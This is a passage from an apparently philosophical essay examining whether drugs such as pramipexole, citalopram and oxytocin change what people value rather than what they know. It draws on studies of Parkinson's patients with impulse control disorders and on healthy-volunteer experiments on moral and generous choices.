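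Some of the confusion goes away if wanting a reward and enjoying it can change separately. According to one theory of addiction, which Scanferla and Djamshidian summarise, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive, so that cues trigger more and more wanting while enjoyment stays the same or declines. People may differ in how far this happens. *A Conditioned Response as a Measure of Impulsive-Compulsive Behaviours in Parkinson's Disease* notes that one person may learn from a cue only that a reward is coming, while another comes to find the cue itself attractive. For Paul, the lights of the casino might be enough to trigger an urge to gamble.

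### Pramipexole and risk in healthy volunteers

Experiments on healthy people can show what pramipexole does without the disease. In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity* (2008), Riba, Krämer and colleagues gave 15 young men a single 0.5 mg dose in one session and a placebo in another, without telling them which was which. The men bet either 5 or 25 cents on each trial and won about half the time. Occasionally a win unexpectedly paid double the usual amount.

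Despite the paper's title, pramipexole didn't make the men take more risks overall. They chose the larger bet 49% of the time on the drug and 47% on placebo, a difference well within chance. The drug's effect appeared only after an unexpected win of 50 cents, when the men tended to play safe on the next bet if they had taken placebo but not if they had taken pramipexole. These results come from 13 men, because one dropped out and another bet 25 cents every time in both sessions.

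Riba and colleagues also scanned the men's brains and found that the striatum responded less to winning on pramipexole. They suggest that a big win felt less rewarding on the drug, so the men took more risks to make up for it. This is possible, but the men didn't report how the wins felt. They may just have been less affected by the previous trial's outcome, which would be closer to a change in learning. The doubled wins also made the larger, 25-cent bet slightly better on average, so the experiment can't show that pramipexole leads people to gamble against their own interests.

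A single dose in healthy young men is also very different from years of treatment in a damaged brain. Zhuang's healthy mice didn't react to pramipexole either. But people without Parkinson's disease do develop impulse control disorders on these drugs, so the disease can't be necessary for them.

### Restraint

If the drugs mainly weaken self-control, affected patients should find it hard to stop an action even when no money or sex is involved. Researchers usually measure this with the stop-signal task. In Hlavatá and colleagues' version, people pressed a key to match the direction of an arrow, but on a quarter of trials the arrow turned red and they had to try not to press. The program made the arrow turn red later after each success and earlier after each failure. A person's average response time minus the average delay before the arrow turned red estimates how long they need to stop.

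Patients with ICDs needed 298 milliseconds, other patients 242 and healthy people 282. These differences weren't significant, but individual scores varied so much that a study of this size could easily have missed a moderate problem. In another task, people had to respond to the letter A and ignore the letter B. Patients with ICDs responded to B by mistake 19% of the time, compared with 26% for other patients and 22% for healthy people. These differences weren't significant either.

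The patients with ICDs did best on the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks and have to find out that the two with the biggest prizes lose money in the long run. In the second half of the game, they picked the good decks an average of 39 more times than the bad ones. Healthy people picked the good decks 15 more times, and the other patients picked the bad decks slightly more often. Hlavatá and colleagues suggest that the patients with ICDs had learned to be careful from painful experience. These patients were also about ten years younger than the other patients, and only five of the 15 had a gambling problem. Scanferla and Djamshidian cite other work in which Parkinson's patients who gambled compulsively did badly on this task.

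Scanferla and Djamshidian report that patients with active impulse control disorders (ICDs) are often faster at stopping an action than other patients or healthy people. A general loss of self-control is therefore unlikely to explain most ICDs.

Patients may still lose control when they face the particular thing they crave. *A circuit‐based approach to modulate hypersexuality in Parkinson's disease* added erotic pictures to a stop-signal task and tested 16 hypersexual patients, 17 other patients and 17 healthy people. It interprets the results as evidence that stronger desire matters more than weaker control. But it also found that the hypersexual patients had a weaker connection between the striatum and a frontal area that helps to stop actions, and it tried magnetic stimulation of this area to improve their restraint. Both explanations may be partly right for these patients.

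Learning and restraint can also be hard to separate. In an experiment that Scanferla and Djamshidian describe, people had to learn when not to respond, without any reward for getting it right. Healthy people learned quickly and patients without ICDs improved gradually, but patients with ICDs were still guessing at the end. They still learned almost nothing when the researchers penalised mistakes. A gambler with this problem would look as if he couldn't stop, when in fact he wasn't learning from his losses.

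### Which explanations survive

Stronger urges explain more of the findings than changes in values, learning or self-control do. They fit patients' reports of a pull they don't approve of, hypersexual patients' willingness to wait longer for erotic pictures, and the greater weight patients give to known rewards when they take their medication. The evidence from laboratory tasks is fairly weak, since Drew and colleagues found no difference on medication between patients with and without ICDs, and Costello and colleagues found none when they pooled 13 studies of reward processing. Still, we shouldn't expect a laboratory reward as small as 50p to produce cravings as strong as those that lead people to lose their homes.

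Biased learning probably contributes to some cases, and it explains gambling best, because a slot machine's long series of wins and losses can teach someone a false expectation. It explains binge eating and hypersexuality less well, because a person who eats a whole cake usually gets what he expected. Weaker restraint is the least likely general explanation of these three, though it may make a strong urge harder to resist.

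The experiments neither support nor rule out a change in values. Some patients reject what they feel driven to do, which shows that an ICD doesn't require new values. We don't know how many patients are like Victor, because researchers seldom ask patients what they think is worth pursuing both before treatment and after an ICD develops.

Different patients quite likely fit different explanations. Houeto, Magnard and colleagues (2016), in *Trait Impulsivity and Anhedonia*, propose two routes to an ICD. In people who were already impulsive, the drugs add to the excitement they seek. People who are depressed, anxious or unable to feel pleasure instead use the medication, and then the behaviour, for relief. Both routes may lead to the same behaviour, such as gambling, and a patient could follow both at once. The high rate of apathy in Drew's patients makes the second route plausible, although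 Houeto and colleagues offer the whole scheme as a hypothesis.

We should be a little suspicious of the explanation that different patients have different causes, because it can explain away almost any negative result. Hlavatá's 15 patients included gamblers, binge eaters, a hoarder and someone who cleaned too much, so averaging their results could easily have hidden a real effect in the gamblers. But the explanation has to be testable, and one test is whether measures taken beforehand predict which behaviour a patient develops. We would have good reason to believe in separate causes if, for instance, patients who learn too little from losses mostly went on to gamble, and patients who respond strongly to sexual pictures mostly became hypersexual.

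Paul is a more useful case than Victor for the argument about caring and knowing. Paul has a new urge that he doesn't approve of, and he could have it without being wrong about the odds. Based on the evidence, patients like him probably exist, which is enough for the first premise if that premise is about urges. But a gambling task with 25-cent bets can't show whether such patients actually understand the odds and the harm.

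## Drugs that shift moral and generous choices in healthy volunteers

Experiments on healthy volunteers avoid most of the problems that make it hard to interpret cases of patients who gamble while taking pramipexole. The volunteers have no disease that could explain a change, researchers randomly assign them to the drug or a placebo, and a single dose leaves little time for new habits to form. The researchers also tell everyone what each choice involves, such as how much money they will gain and how many electric shocks a stranger will get. If people on the drug choose differently from people on the placebo despite having the same information, the most likely explanation is that the drug changed how much they care about the money or the shocks.

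### Harmful dilemmas and unfair offers

In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues tested citalopram, a common antidepressant that makes the chemical messenger serotonin act for longer by stopping cells from taking it back after they release it. NEJM Clinician reports that 24 healthy volunteers took part. Each took citalopram, atomoxetine and a placebo in separate sessions, without knowing which was which. Atomoxetine has the same effect on noradrenaline as citalopram has on serotonin.

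The volunteers judged whether it was acceptable to harm one person to save several. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people find it more acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track with one worker than to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, report that citalopram made people less likely to approve of the harm than atomoxetine or placebo did, but only when the harm was direct and vivid, as on the footbridge. Almost all of the effect came from volunteers who scored high on an empathy questionnaire, but with only 24 people in the study, a comparison between halves of the group isn't very reliable.

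People's judgments about imaginary cases are a fairly poor measure of how much they care about others. *Normal Human Variation*, which discusses whether such drugs make people morally better or worse, points out that the dilemmas involved harm to innocent people, so they don't show that someone on citalopram would hesitate to tackle a hijacker. The wording of the question can also mislead. Siegel and Crockett describe an experiment by Pastötter and colleagues in which negative emotions made people more likely to say "no" both when asked if harming one person was permissible and when asked if *not* harming him was permissible. If citalopram made people more likely to say "no", they would seem more averse to harm without caring any more about the victim.

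The same volunteers played the ultimatum game, which doesn't have this problem. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone offered £2 out of £10 will often reject it, giving up £2 so that the proposer loses £8. Volunteers rejected fewer unfair offers on citalopram, and in another study people rejected more unfair offers after researchers temporarily lowered their serotonin. Neither mood nor the ability to hold back a response explained these results.

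Citalopram changed how people responded to the offers but not how fair they thought the offers were. This is close to the evidence needed to show that a drug can change what people care about without changing what they know. What the volunteers cared about more on citalopram is less clear. Crockett's team thinks they were less willing to hurt the proposer, but they may just have wanted the £2 more.

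### Paying to prevent electric shocks

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 89 people citalopram or a placebo in one experiment and 86 people levodopa or a placebo in another. They set the strength of an electric shock to the wrist so that each person found it mildly painful but tolerable. Each person then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The person choosing always received the money, but the shocks went to an anonymous stranger in half of the trials and to the person choosing in the other half. At the end, a computer picked one trial and carried out the choice. Nobody, including the experimenters, could find out what a particular person had chosen, so the volunteers had no reputation to protect.

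Leaving out a term for loss aversion (the tendency to mind losses more than one enjoys equal gains), the model that Crockett and colleagues fitted to these choices is:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the person's aversion to harm. ΔV is how much better or worse the person finds the more painful option. Suppose that option offers 10 more units of money and 10 more shocks. For someone with κ = 0.40, ΔV is 0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 10 = 2, so they accept. For someone with κ = 0.55, it is 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 10 = −1, so they refuse. The two people could choose differently even if they agreed about what is on offer.

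In the model, a person is indifferent when ΔV is zero, which happens when the money per shock equals κ / (1 − κ). This is the most they would give up to prevent a shock. It is about 0.67 units at κ = 0.40 and 1.22 at κ = 0.55, so a fairly small rise in κ nearly doubles it. Real people are less consistent than this, and the full model predicts only how likely they are to accept. It correctly predicted about 84% of the choices.

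On placebo, most people would give up more money to spare the stranger a shock than to spare themselves one. The difference was about 10p per shock. Crockett and colleagues call such people hyperaltruistic. The table gives the prices for the citalopram experiment and the levodopa figures from The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Psychiatric drugs can affect moral decisions about willingness to harm*.

| Group | To prevent a shock to oneself | To prevent a shock to the stranger |
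|---|---|---|
| Placebo (citalopram experiment) | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |
| Levodopa | 35p | 35p |

People on citalopram gave themselves 30 fewer shocks and the stranger 35 fewer over the whole experiment. Their κ was higher by about 0.6 standard deviations for shocks to themselves and 0.5 for shocks to the stranger, both moderate effects. People who weighed less, and so got more of the drug per kilogram, showed a larger effect.

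Crockett and colleagues checked several other explanations. Pain thresholds were the same on citalopram as on placebo, so the drug didn't make the shocks hurt more. Loss aversion was also unchanged. To rule out impulsiveness, the team made people press a key to increase the shocks in half of the trials and to reduce them in the other half. If the drug had only made people slower to act, it would have pushed their choices in opposite directions in the two halves, but this did not explain the results. Volunteers also rated their feelings on 16 scales. Those on citalopram felt somewhat more "feeble", "troubled" and "incompetent", though the differences were not significant after correction for the number of scales. The effect on κ remained significant after adjusting for these feelings, but only just (P = 0.047 for oneself and 0.049 for the stranger).

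A higher κ means both more weight on the shocks and less weight on the money, so we can't tell from the model whether people on citalopram minded the shocks more or wanted the money less. Either would be a change in what they cared about. Citalopram made people more reluctant to trade pain for money, but it raised the price they put on their own pain and on someone else's by about the same proportion, so it doesn't seem to have made them more moral in particular.

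Levodopa had a weaker effect. It didn't significantly change either price, but it closed the gap between them (P = 0.040), and people on it gave the stranger about ten more shocks. When Crockett and colleagues counted shocks instead of using the model, the effect on the gap was no longer significant (P = 0.084). Levodopa's effect on the gap also didn't differ significantly from citalopram's.

One of Crockett and colleagues' explanations for the levodopa result would undermine the second premise. Nobody knows exactly how bad a shock feels to a stranger, so people may be generous to avoid causing more pain than they intend. If levodopa made them feel surer about the stranger's pain, it changed something like a belief. People on placebo also took longer to decide for the stranger, and levodopa reduced this delay, as the explanation predicts. But the result also fits their other explanation,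 that people feel relief when the shocks go to someone else and levodopa strengthens the response to that relief. Dopamine drugs can affect beliefs about other people. In *Dopamine manipulations modulate paranoid social inferences in healthy people*, volunteers who took haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, were less inclined to think that a partner who kept all the money meant them harm.

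The strongest evidence for the argument therefore comes from the choices that affected only the volunteers themselves. Volunteers on citalopram gave up about 70% more money to avoid the shock than those on placebo, even though it hurt them no more. They had just felt the shock, and they didn't have to guess what anyone else would feel.

### Tolcapone and unequal splits

Tolcapone blocks an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, mostly in the frontal cortex. In *Dopamine Modulates Egalitarian Behavior in Humans*, Sáez, Zhu and colleagues (2015) gave 35 volunteers a single dose in one session and a placebo in another. The volunteers played a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how many tokens to keep and how many to give to an anonymous stranger. The exchange rate varied, so a token might be worth $3 to the volunteer and $1 to the stranger, or the reverse. As a result, the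 choice that gave the most money was often different from the one that split it equally.

Tolcapone didn't make people more generous. They gave away about $48 on placebo and $46 on the drug, a difference well within chance. But the average gap between the two payoffs fell from $87 to $80. Sáez and colleagues describe how much a person likes a split with two formulas, where Ms is the person's own money and Mo is the stranger's:

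U = Ms − α(Ms − Mo) when the person gets more

U = Ms − β(Mo − Ms) when the stranger gets more

On tolcapone, α rose from 0.39 to 0.49 and β from 0.20 to 0.37. Suppose someone can either take $60 and leave the stranger $20, or choose an equal split of $42 each. With α at 0.39, the unequal split is worth 60 − 0.39 × 40 = 44.4 to them, so they prefer it. With α at 0.49, it is worth 40.4, so they choose the equal split. The rise in β means people also minded more when the stranger came out ahead, so the drug made them more egalitarian but not kinder.

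Learning can't easily explain this result, because the volunteers got no feedback during the game. Risk-taking is also an unlikely explanation, because they knew what each player would get from a given split. Their choices were as consistent on the drug as on placebo, so they were probably paying as much attention. They couldn't tell which pill they had taken.

Levodopa and tolcapone both raise dopamine, but other experiments have found that levodopa makes people more selfish. Sáez and colleagues suggest that levodopa boosts brief bursts of dopamine as well as its background level, while tolcapone raises the background level and weakens the bursts. They proposed testing this explanation with methylphenidate, which should affect dopamine much as tolcapone does, but mainly in the striatum. *Toward a Unifying Account of Dopamine's Role in Cost-Benefit Decision Making* reports that methylphenidate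 had no significant effect on giving. This result doesn't settle whether the explanation is right, since tolcapone had no effect on the amount people gave either.

Results with other dopamine drugs are even harder to reconcile. *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* describes an experiment in which women on a small dose of pramipexole gave less to people close to them and more to people they hardly knew. In another experiment, amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, made women less generous and men more generous, but only towards people close to them. In *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease*, medication made patients more willing to work for a stranger, relative to working for themselves, which is roughly the opposite of what levodopa did in the shock experiment. Dopamine clearly doesn't just raise or lower generosity, and some of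 these effects may be chance findings from small samples.

### Whether the drugs only change emotion

A drug that calms or upsets people could change their moral choices without affecting their moral concern. Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, tested this with propranolol, which blocks some effects of noradrenaline and slows the heart. If people refuse to push the man off the footbridge because the idea agitates them, propranolol should make them more likely to approve of pushing him.

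Terbeck and colleagues gave 40 people either propranolol or a placebo and asked them to rate 20 dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. Those on propranolol found direct, personal harm less acceptable, by 0.72 standard deviations. They rated impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a trolley, much as the placebo group did. Propranolol slowed heart rate but made no difference to reported mood. The researchers found no sign in the pattern of answers that it had impaired working memory.

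This counts against the idea that bodily arousal drives people's aversion to harm, though it doesn't rule out less arousing emotions such as guilt. The study was small, and each person took only one of the two pills, so the groups may have differed from the start. Terbeck and colleagues also asked people whether they would carry out the act themselves. Propranolol didn't change their answers, perhaps because most people had already said they wouldn't. Taken at face value, though, the drug changed what people judged to be right without changing what they were prepared to do. In *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024) found that the sedative lorazepam changed people's choices but not their judgements.

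The first premise can still hold even if a drug works through emotion. According to *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, oxytocin increases guilt and shame, which makes people less willing to harm others. Someone who feels guilty at the thought of hurting a stranger arguably cares more about the stranger. The objection that a drug works through emotion is stronger when the emotion has nothing to do with the victim, as when a gloomy person says "no" to everything.

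Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, a 2025 study, used a similar trade-off between money and shocks. People were hyperaltruistic, meaning they cared more about a stranger's pain than their own, when they could gain money but not when they could lose it. Oxytocin restored the extra concern for the stranger and made people more likely to think of the task as harming someone. It may have changed how they saw the task rather than how much they cared about the stranger.

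### Oxytocin and trust

Research on oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and social attachment, is a warning for the whole field. In 2005 Kosfeld and colleagues gave people a nasal spray of oxytocin or placebo before they played a trust game. In this game, as *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes it, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to send back. People given oxytocin sent more than those given placebo. A separate experiment found no such effect on risk-taking, so the hormone seemed to affect trust itself.

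By 2015, six studies had failed to replicate the result, according to a review that *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* cites. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reported two failed attempts to reproduce another finding, that oxytocin made people less careful about sealing an envelope of confidential information. Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher on the 2005 study, then helped run a much larger replication with 677 men, which *Oxytocin and Trust* describes. In 2020, he and his colleagues concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

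Kroll and colleagues later tested another 211 people and combined their data with part of the 2020 sample, for a total of 532. They found no increase in trust, and the pooled data showed that any effect must be too small for most laboratories to study.

The 2020 data did contain a hint that oxytocin might work in men who don't trust others easily. In August 2026, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues reported a preregistered test of this idea in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. Among 359 such men, those on oxytocin sent about 15% more money. Adding 219 similar men from an earlier study raised the figure to 16.9%, but the new sample alone is the better guide if the earlier data helped suggest the hypothesis. Kroll and colleagues had found no sign that the effect depended on how trusting people were, though they had fewer distrustful men. The new result is fairly convincing,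 but it is much narrower than the original claim, and nobody knows whether it applies to women.

Even a reliable effect on trust would be weak evidence for the argument, because oxytocin may have changed what the men believed about the other player rather than what they wanted. Fehr told the University of Zurich that oxytocin may strengthen people's expectation that others will cooperate. If so, the men sent more money because they expected to get more back.

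### What small shifts show about lasting values

The citalopram and levodopa studies of moral choice are about as small as the early oxytocin studies, and many of their P values are only just below 0.05. The citalopram findings are more credible than the levodopa findings because they include two kinds of real choice, and lowering serotonin had the opposite effect to citalopram on one of them. Direct replications with several hundred people would make it much clearer how far to trust either set of findings.

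There is more evidence on choices that affect only the person choosing. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, a preregistered meta-analysis, pools placebo-controlled experiments on healthy volunteers and links the two chemicals to reward and punishment in different ways. In *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, levodopa and citalopram changed how 90 volunteers learned from rewards and punishments. The drugs may therefore affect moral choices by changing how people weigh good and bad outcomes in general.

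The drugs had only small effects in these experiments. In the tolcapone study, how unequally someone split the money on placebo predicted almost perfectly how unequally they split it on the drug (R² = 0.94). People stayed about as selfish or fair as they had been, with a slight shift towards equality. The longest treatment that Siegel and Crockett describe lasted two weeks, after which people on citalopram behaved less selfishly in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Siegel and Crockett point out that people also cooperate more when they expect their partner to, so the drug may have changed what people believed about their partners. Crockett and colleagues also warn that the drugs probably act differently in patients, who are the people who take them for years.

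In the studies of money and shocks, as in the gambling tasks, researchers didn't ask volunteers whether they approved of their choices on reflection. A researcher could easily find out by showing people their choices a week later, without saying which ones they had made on the drug, and asking which they would stand by.

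## What patients know about their own behaviour and its harm

The volunteers in the shock experiments knew what each choice involved because the researchers had told them. Nobody gives a gambler on pramipexole such a summary, so the second premise, that the treatment left what he knows intact, needs evidence of its own. The premise is also rather coarse, because a patient can be right about some things and wrong about others. Victor, the invented gambler who is glad that something finally excites him, might say this:

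| What he might know | What Victor says |
|---|---|
| The facts of the act | I lose about €300 a week on slot machines. |
| Its consequences | My savings will run out in two years. |
| How others will judge it | My daughter would be furious. |
| That he has changed | I was always like this underneath. |
| That the drug is the cause | It has nothing to do with my tablets. |

Victor is right about the first three and wrong about the last two. The first two matter most, because someone who doesn't know that he is losing money, or what the losses will do, lacks knowledge of his acts and their consequences. Not knowing that the drug is the cause matters least, because if nobody told Victor about this side effect, pramipexole hasn't taken that knowledge from him. His mistake about having changed is a bigger problem for the argument, because he used to know that he was cautious and may have lost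 that true belief since he started the drug.

### Patients who notice but don't tell their doctors

Doctors often hear nothing about these behaviours, possibly because patients are unaware of them. Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, sent questionnaires to 170 patients in the Swedish county of Skåne and analysed 43 replies. Of these patients, 21 (49%) had told clinic staff about their impulse control disorder (ICD), and only six (14%) said staff had asked. For 15 patients, the subject had never come up, even as a warning.

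All 170 patients had reported the behaviour, or something like it, on a routine screening form, yet the hospital records of 124 of them didn't mention an ICD. One of the form's two questions also covered hobbies and internet use, so some of the 124 may not have had a disorder. Still, many of them had evidently noticed a change and reported it, so the gaps in the records mostly weren't due to patients being unaware of the behaviour.

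Of the 43 patients, 24 had noticed for themselves that their behaviour might be connected with their medication. The other 19 reported that the behaviour had become worse during treatment but hadn't linked this to the medication. We can't tell from the survey how many patients fail to notice any change, because they would have left the form blank and never received a questionnaire.

In *Parkinson's Impulse‐Control Scale for the Severity Rating of Impulse‐Control Behaviors*, Okai, Askey‐Jones and colleagues (2016) interviewed 92 people and found 19 cases that a standard self-report questionnaire had missed. The interview starts by asking whether a behaviour has occurred in the past month, whether it is related to Parkinson's disease, and whether the patient or carer thinks it has become worse since treatment began. The interviewer records the behaviour even if the patient doesn't think it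 is a problem. Ten of the 19 cases were overeating and only two were gambling, which is probably harder to overlook. Many of these patients must have been able to describe what they did once someone asked, but interviewers could also use information from relatives, so some may have been unaware of their behaviour.

### Lacking insight and not minding

For *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine hypersexual patients with Parkinson's disease for between two and almost four hours each. All nine had noticed a change in their sexual thoughts or behaviour, and mainly blamed their medication. Yet six said the behaviour fitted their personal values. One woman regretted not having had more sex earlier in her life.

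Tayim and colleagues conclude that most of the nine patients lacked insight. But they define insight partly as seeing the condition as unnatural and sincerely wanting to reduce it, so a patient who fully understands the behaviour but doesn't mind it counts as lacking insight. If insight means only recognising the change, the harm and the probable cause, most of these patients seem to have had a good deal of it. All nine described harm to at least one part of their lives, and even those the researchers classed as lacking insight could see how the behaviour was affecting their partners.

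The same ambiguity affects broader claims. According to Scanferla and Djamshidian, many patients with ICDs don't consider their symptoms a problem. One patient might say his gambling isn't a problem because he thinks he is losing very little money, while another knows how much he is losing and thinks the fun is worth it. Only the first is wrong about the harm. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask how much patients lose and, separately, whether the losses matter to them. Most questionnaires don't ask these questions separately.

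Tayim's nine patients aren't typical. They had all told a clinic about their hypersexuality or reported it on a form, and another 24 who initially reported it never took part, some because they were embarrassed. The study shows that a patient can know about both the change and its cause and still approve of the behaviour, but we can't tell from it how often this happens.

### Comparing patients with the people who live with them

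Caregivers can see things that patients miss, so comparing their accounts might reveal a lack of awareness. In *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026) gave the same two questionnaires to 42 patients on pramipexole or ropinirole and to a caregiver each patient had chosen. On the first questionnaire, the average totals were almost equal, at 8.7 from patients and 8.4 from caregivers. Twenty patients gave themselves a higher score than their caregiver gave them, 17 a lower one and five the same. On the second, patients reported significantly more problems than their caregivers did.

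An earlier Swiss study by Baumann-Vogel and colleagues used the second questionnaire with 64 pairs and found the opposite for hypersexuality, punding and overuse of medication. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) cites what appears to be the same study, in which relatives reported hypersexuality in 55% of patients but only 17% of patients reported it themselves.

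Staubo and colleagues point out that the Swiss patients had been ill for longer (11.8 years on average, compared with 7.6) and that people may know more about ICDs now than when the Swiss patients were studied. The way patients were selected may also matter. Staubo and colleagues excluded anyone who showed signs of cognitive impairment, and fewer than half of the patients in their project had a caregiver who completed the forms. Patients who were hiding their behaviour had good reason not to ask a caregiver to fill in a questionnaire about it.

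Patients and their caregivers also disagreed a lot, even though their average scores were equal. In about 95% of pairs, the patient's score would be expected to fall within roughly 19 points of the caregiver's, which is a very wide range when the average is under nine. Three patients' own answers put them above the cut-off for hypersexuality, but their caregivers' answers did not. These three knew about behaviour that their caregivers had either not seen or not reported. When a patient reports more than the caregiver does, that is evidence that the patient knows what he is doing.

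When the caregiver reports more than the patient does, the patient may be unaware, may be hiding something, or may just disagree about what counts as too much. Comparing this with apathy helps a little, because people probably have less reason to hide a loss of drive than a visit to a prostitute. In *Unawareness of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, caregivers of 67 patients still rated apathy higher than the patients did, by 28.1 points to 23.5. They disagreed about planning and starting activities but not significantly about emotion. This suggests that some patients don't notice how they have changed, though a tired spouse who does all the housework might also exaggerate.

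### What hiding the losses shows

Suppose Victor intercepts his bank statements before his daughter can open them. This is good evidence that he knows the first three things in the table, since he must know that he is losing money and expect her to be angry. But it isn't evidence that he thinks gambling is wrong, because he would also hide the statements if he thought his daughter was a prude.

One of Tayim's patients could predict how other people would judge his behaviour, but he didn't share their judgement. He had started going to naturist clubs and massage parlours, and he was fairly comfortable with his new interests. But he had told only one old friend that anything was going on, and he said that running into someone he knew outside the club would be terrible because people might think he was "a weirdo".

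Even trying to stop doesn't always show that a patient disapproves of the behaviour. Six of the nine had tried to cut down, but one of them abstained only to make his wife happy. Paul, the invented gambler, gives his bank card to his daughter, which is better evidence of disapproval if it was his idea and she hadn't complained.

Scanferla and Djamshidian mention shame, denial and ignorance of the drug link as reasons why doctors don't hear about ICDs. Each implies something different about what the patient knows. A patient who is ashamed knows what he has done and judges himself for it. One of the women Tayim interviewed felt ashamed of masturbating because she was brought up to think it was dirty. "Denial" can mean telling the doctor something false or sincerely believing it, and only a sincere false belief counts against the second premise. The American Parkinson Disease Association describes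 a patient who kept buying things, including 25 fire extinguishers, and later explained that they were gifts for employees. He may have been lying or may have believed his own excuse.

A patient who doesn't know about the drug link may not mention his shopping simply because he thinks it doesn't concern a neurologist. Ignorance of the link can also lead to shame. Tayim and colleagues found that patients who blamed themselves for their hypersexuality felt worse about it than those who blamed something external. One man called himself a "horrible person" after a doctor failed to explain what was happening to him.

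Staubo and colleagues suggest that patients may also hide their behaviour because they fear the doctor will reduce a drug that helps them move. A patient who keeps quiet for this reason knows that the drug is the cause. The man who visited massage parlours had tried to come off ropinirole a few weeks before his interview. He found it unbearable and said he would rather be hypersexual.

Researchers could separate these explanations fairly easily. If patients report more when their answers are anonymous, they were hiding something. If they report more after someone explains the side effect, they probably hadn't realised their behaviour was relevant. Patients who still report nothing, despite bank records showing heavy losses, are the most likely to be truly unaware of what they are doing.

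### Understanding the losses and weighing them

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. An unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone lacks capacity.

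Understanding and retaining information clearly belong to knowing. Weighing is harder to classify. Suppose Paul, Karim and Victor each expect an evening at the casino to cost €100. Victor thinks the excitement is worth €150, so he goes. He has weighed the loss and found it acceptable. Paul thinks the excitement is worth €40 and goes anyway, so he weighed the loss properly, but this had no effect on what he did. Karim can state the cost if asked, but once he sees the machines, he doesn't think of it.

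Karim's problem is at least partly a failure of knowledge, because a fact is little use to him if he can't recall it when he needs it. Victor differs from Paul only in how much he cares about excitement. Paul's problem is motivation or self-control, but the law may still count it as an inability to weigh information. The Act's code of practice gives the example of someone with anorexia who understands the consequences of not eating but whose compulsion not to eat is too strong to ignore.

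A patient whose beliefs are all true can therefore still fail the legal test, so failing it doesn't refute the second premise. Passing it doesn't prove the premise either, because a patient can fully understand a proposed operation and still overestimate his chances at roulette. It seems best to treat having the facts in mind as part of knowing, and the weight a person gives them as part of caring. If that weight were also part of knowing, any change in what someone cares about would be a change in what they know, and the argument would fail by definition.

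### Levy's case for a failure of belief

Courts have long distinguished people who don't understand what they are doing, or that it is wrong, from people who understand but can't act accordingly. Gregory Pontone, a psychiatrist writing for the American Parkinson Disease Association, puts people with impulse control disorders (ICDs) in the second group. He says, without offering data, that a compulsive gambler knows it is wrong to spend his retirement savings but can't resist the urge.

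In *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2014) argues instead that when addicts take a drug, they usually judge that taking it is the best thing to do, all things considered. His first reason is how they behave. An addict may have to find money, contact a dealer, drive across town and find somewhere private. An irresistible desire might make someone swallow a pill in front of them, but it is less plausible that it could drive such a long and careful plan. Addicts also respond to ordinary incentives, and most eventually quit when they have something better to do.

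The same people also put effort into avoiding drugs, which suggests that at other times they judge that they should abstain. Levy's explanation is that their judgement swings back and forth. He starts from the theory that the brain predicts what it will sense and revises its model of the world when a prediction fails. Dopamine cells respond to unexpected rewards and, after learning, to cues that predict them. Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, so every dose registers as better than expected, however many the person has already taken. A cue such as a familiar street corner then produces a large prediction error. The brain can reduce the error by returning to an old model in which the drug is worth taking, and the addict comes to believe that it is. Once he has taken the drug or moved away from the cue, his brain returns to the model in which he should abstain.

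This would explain why, as Levy notes, most American soldiers who came home from Vietnam addicted to heroin gave it up with little trouble, since they had left the cues behind. He also cites experiments on "ego depletion", in which people who had just used a lot of self-control chose more tempting goods, even when the goods would arrive days later. That looks more like a change of judgement than a momentary loss of control. But when Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated a standard ego-depletion experiment in 23 laboratories in 2016, they found almost no effect, so this part of the case is now weak. Levy also calls the brain mechanism speculative.

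The theory doesn't perfectly fit Parkinson's patients. Pramipexole activates dopamine receptors all the time, whereas Levy's mechanism depends on bursts of dopamine at particular moments. But cues seem to trigger extra dopamine release in patients with ICDs, and gambling like Jean-Michel's is long and organised.

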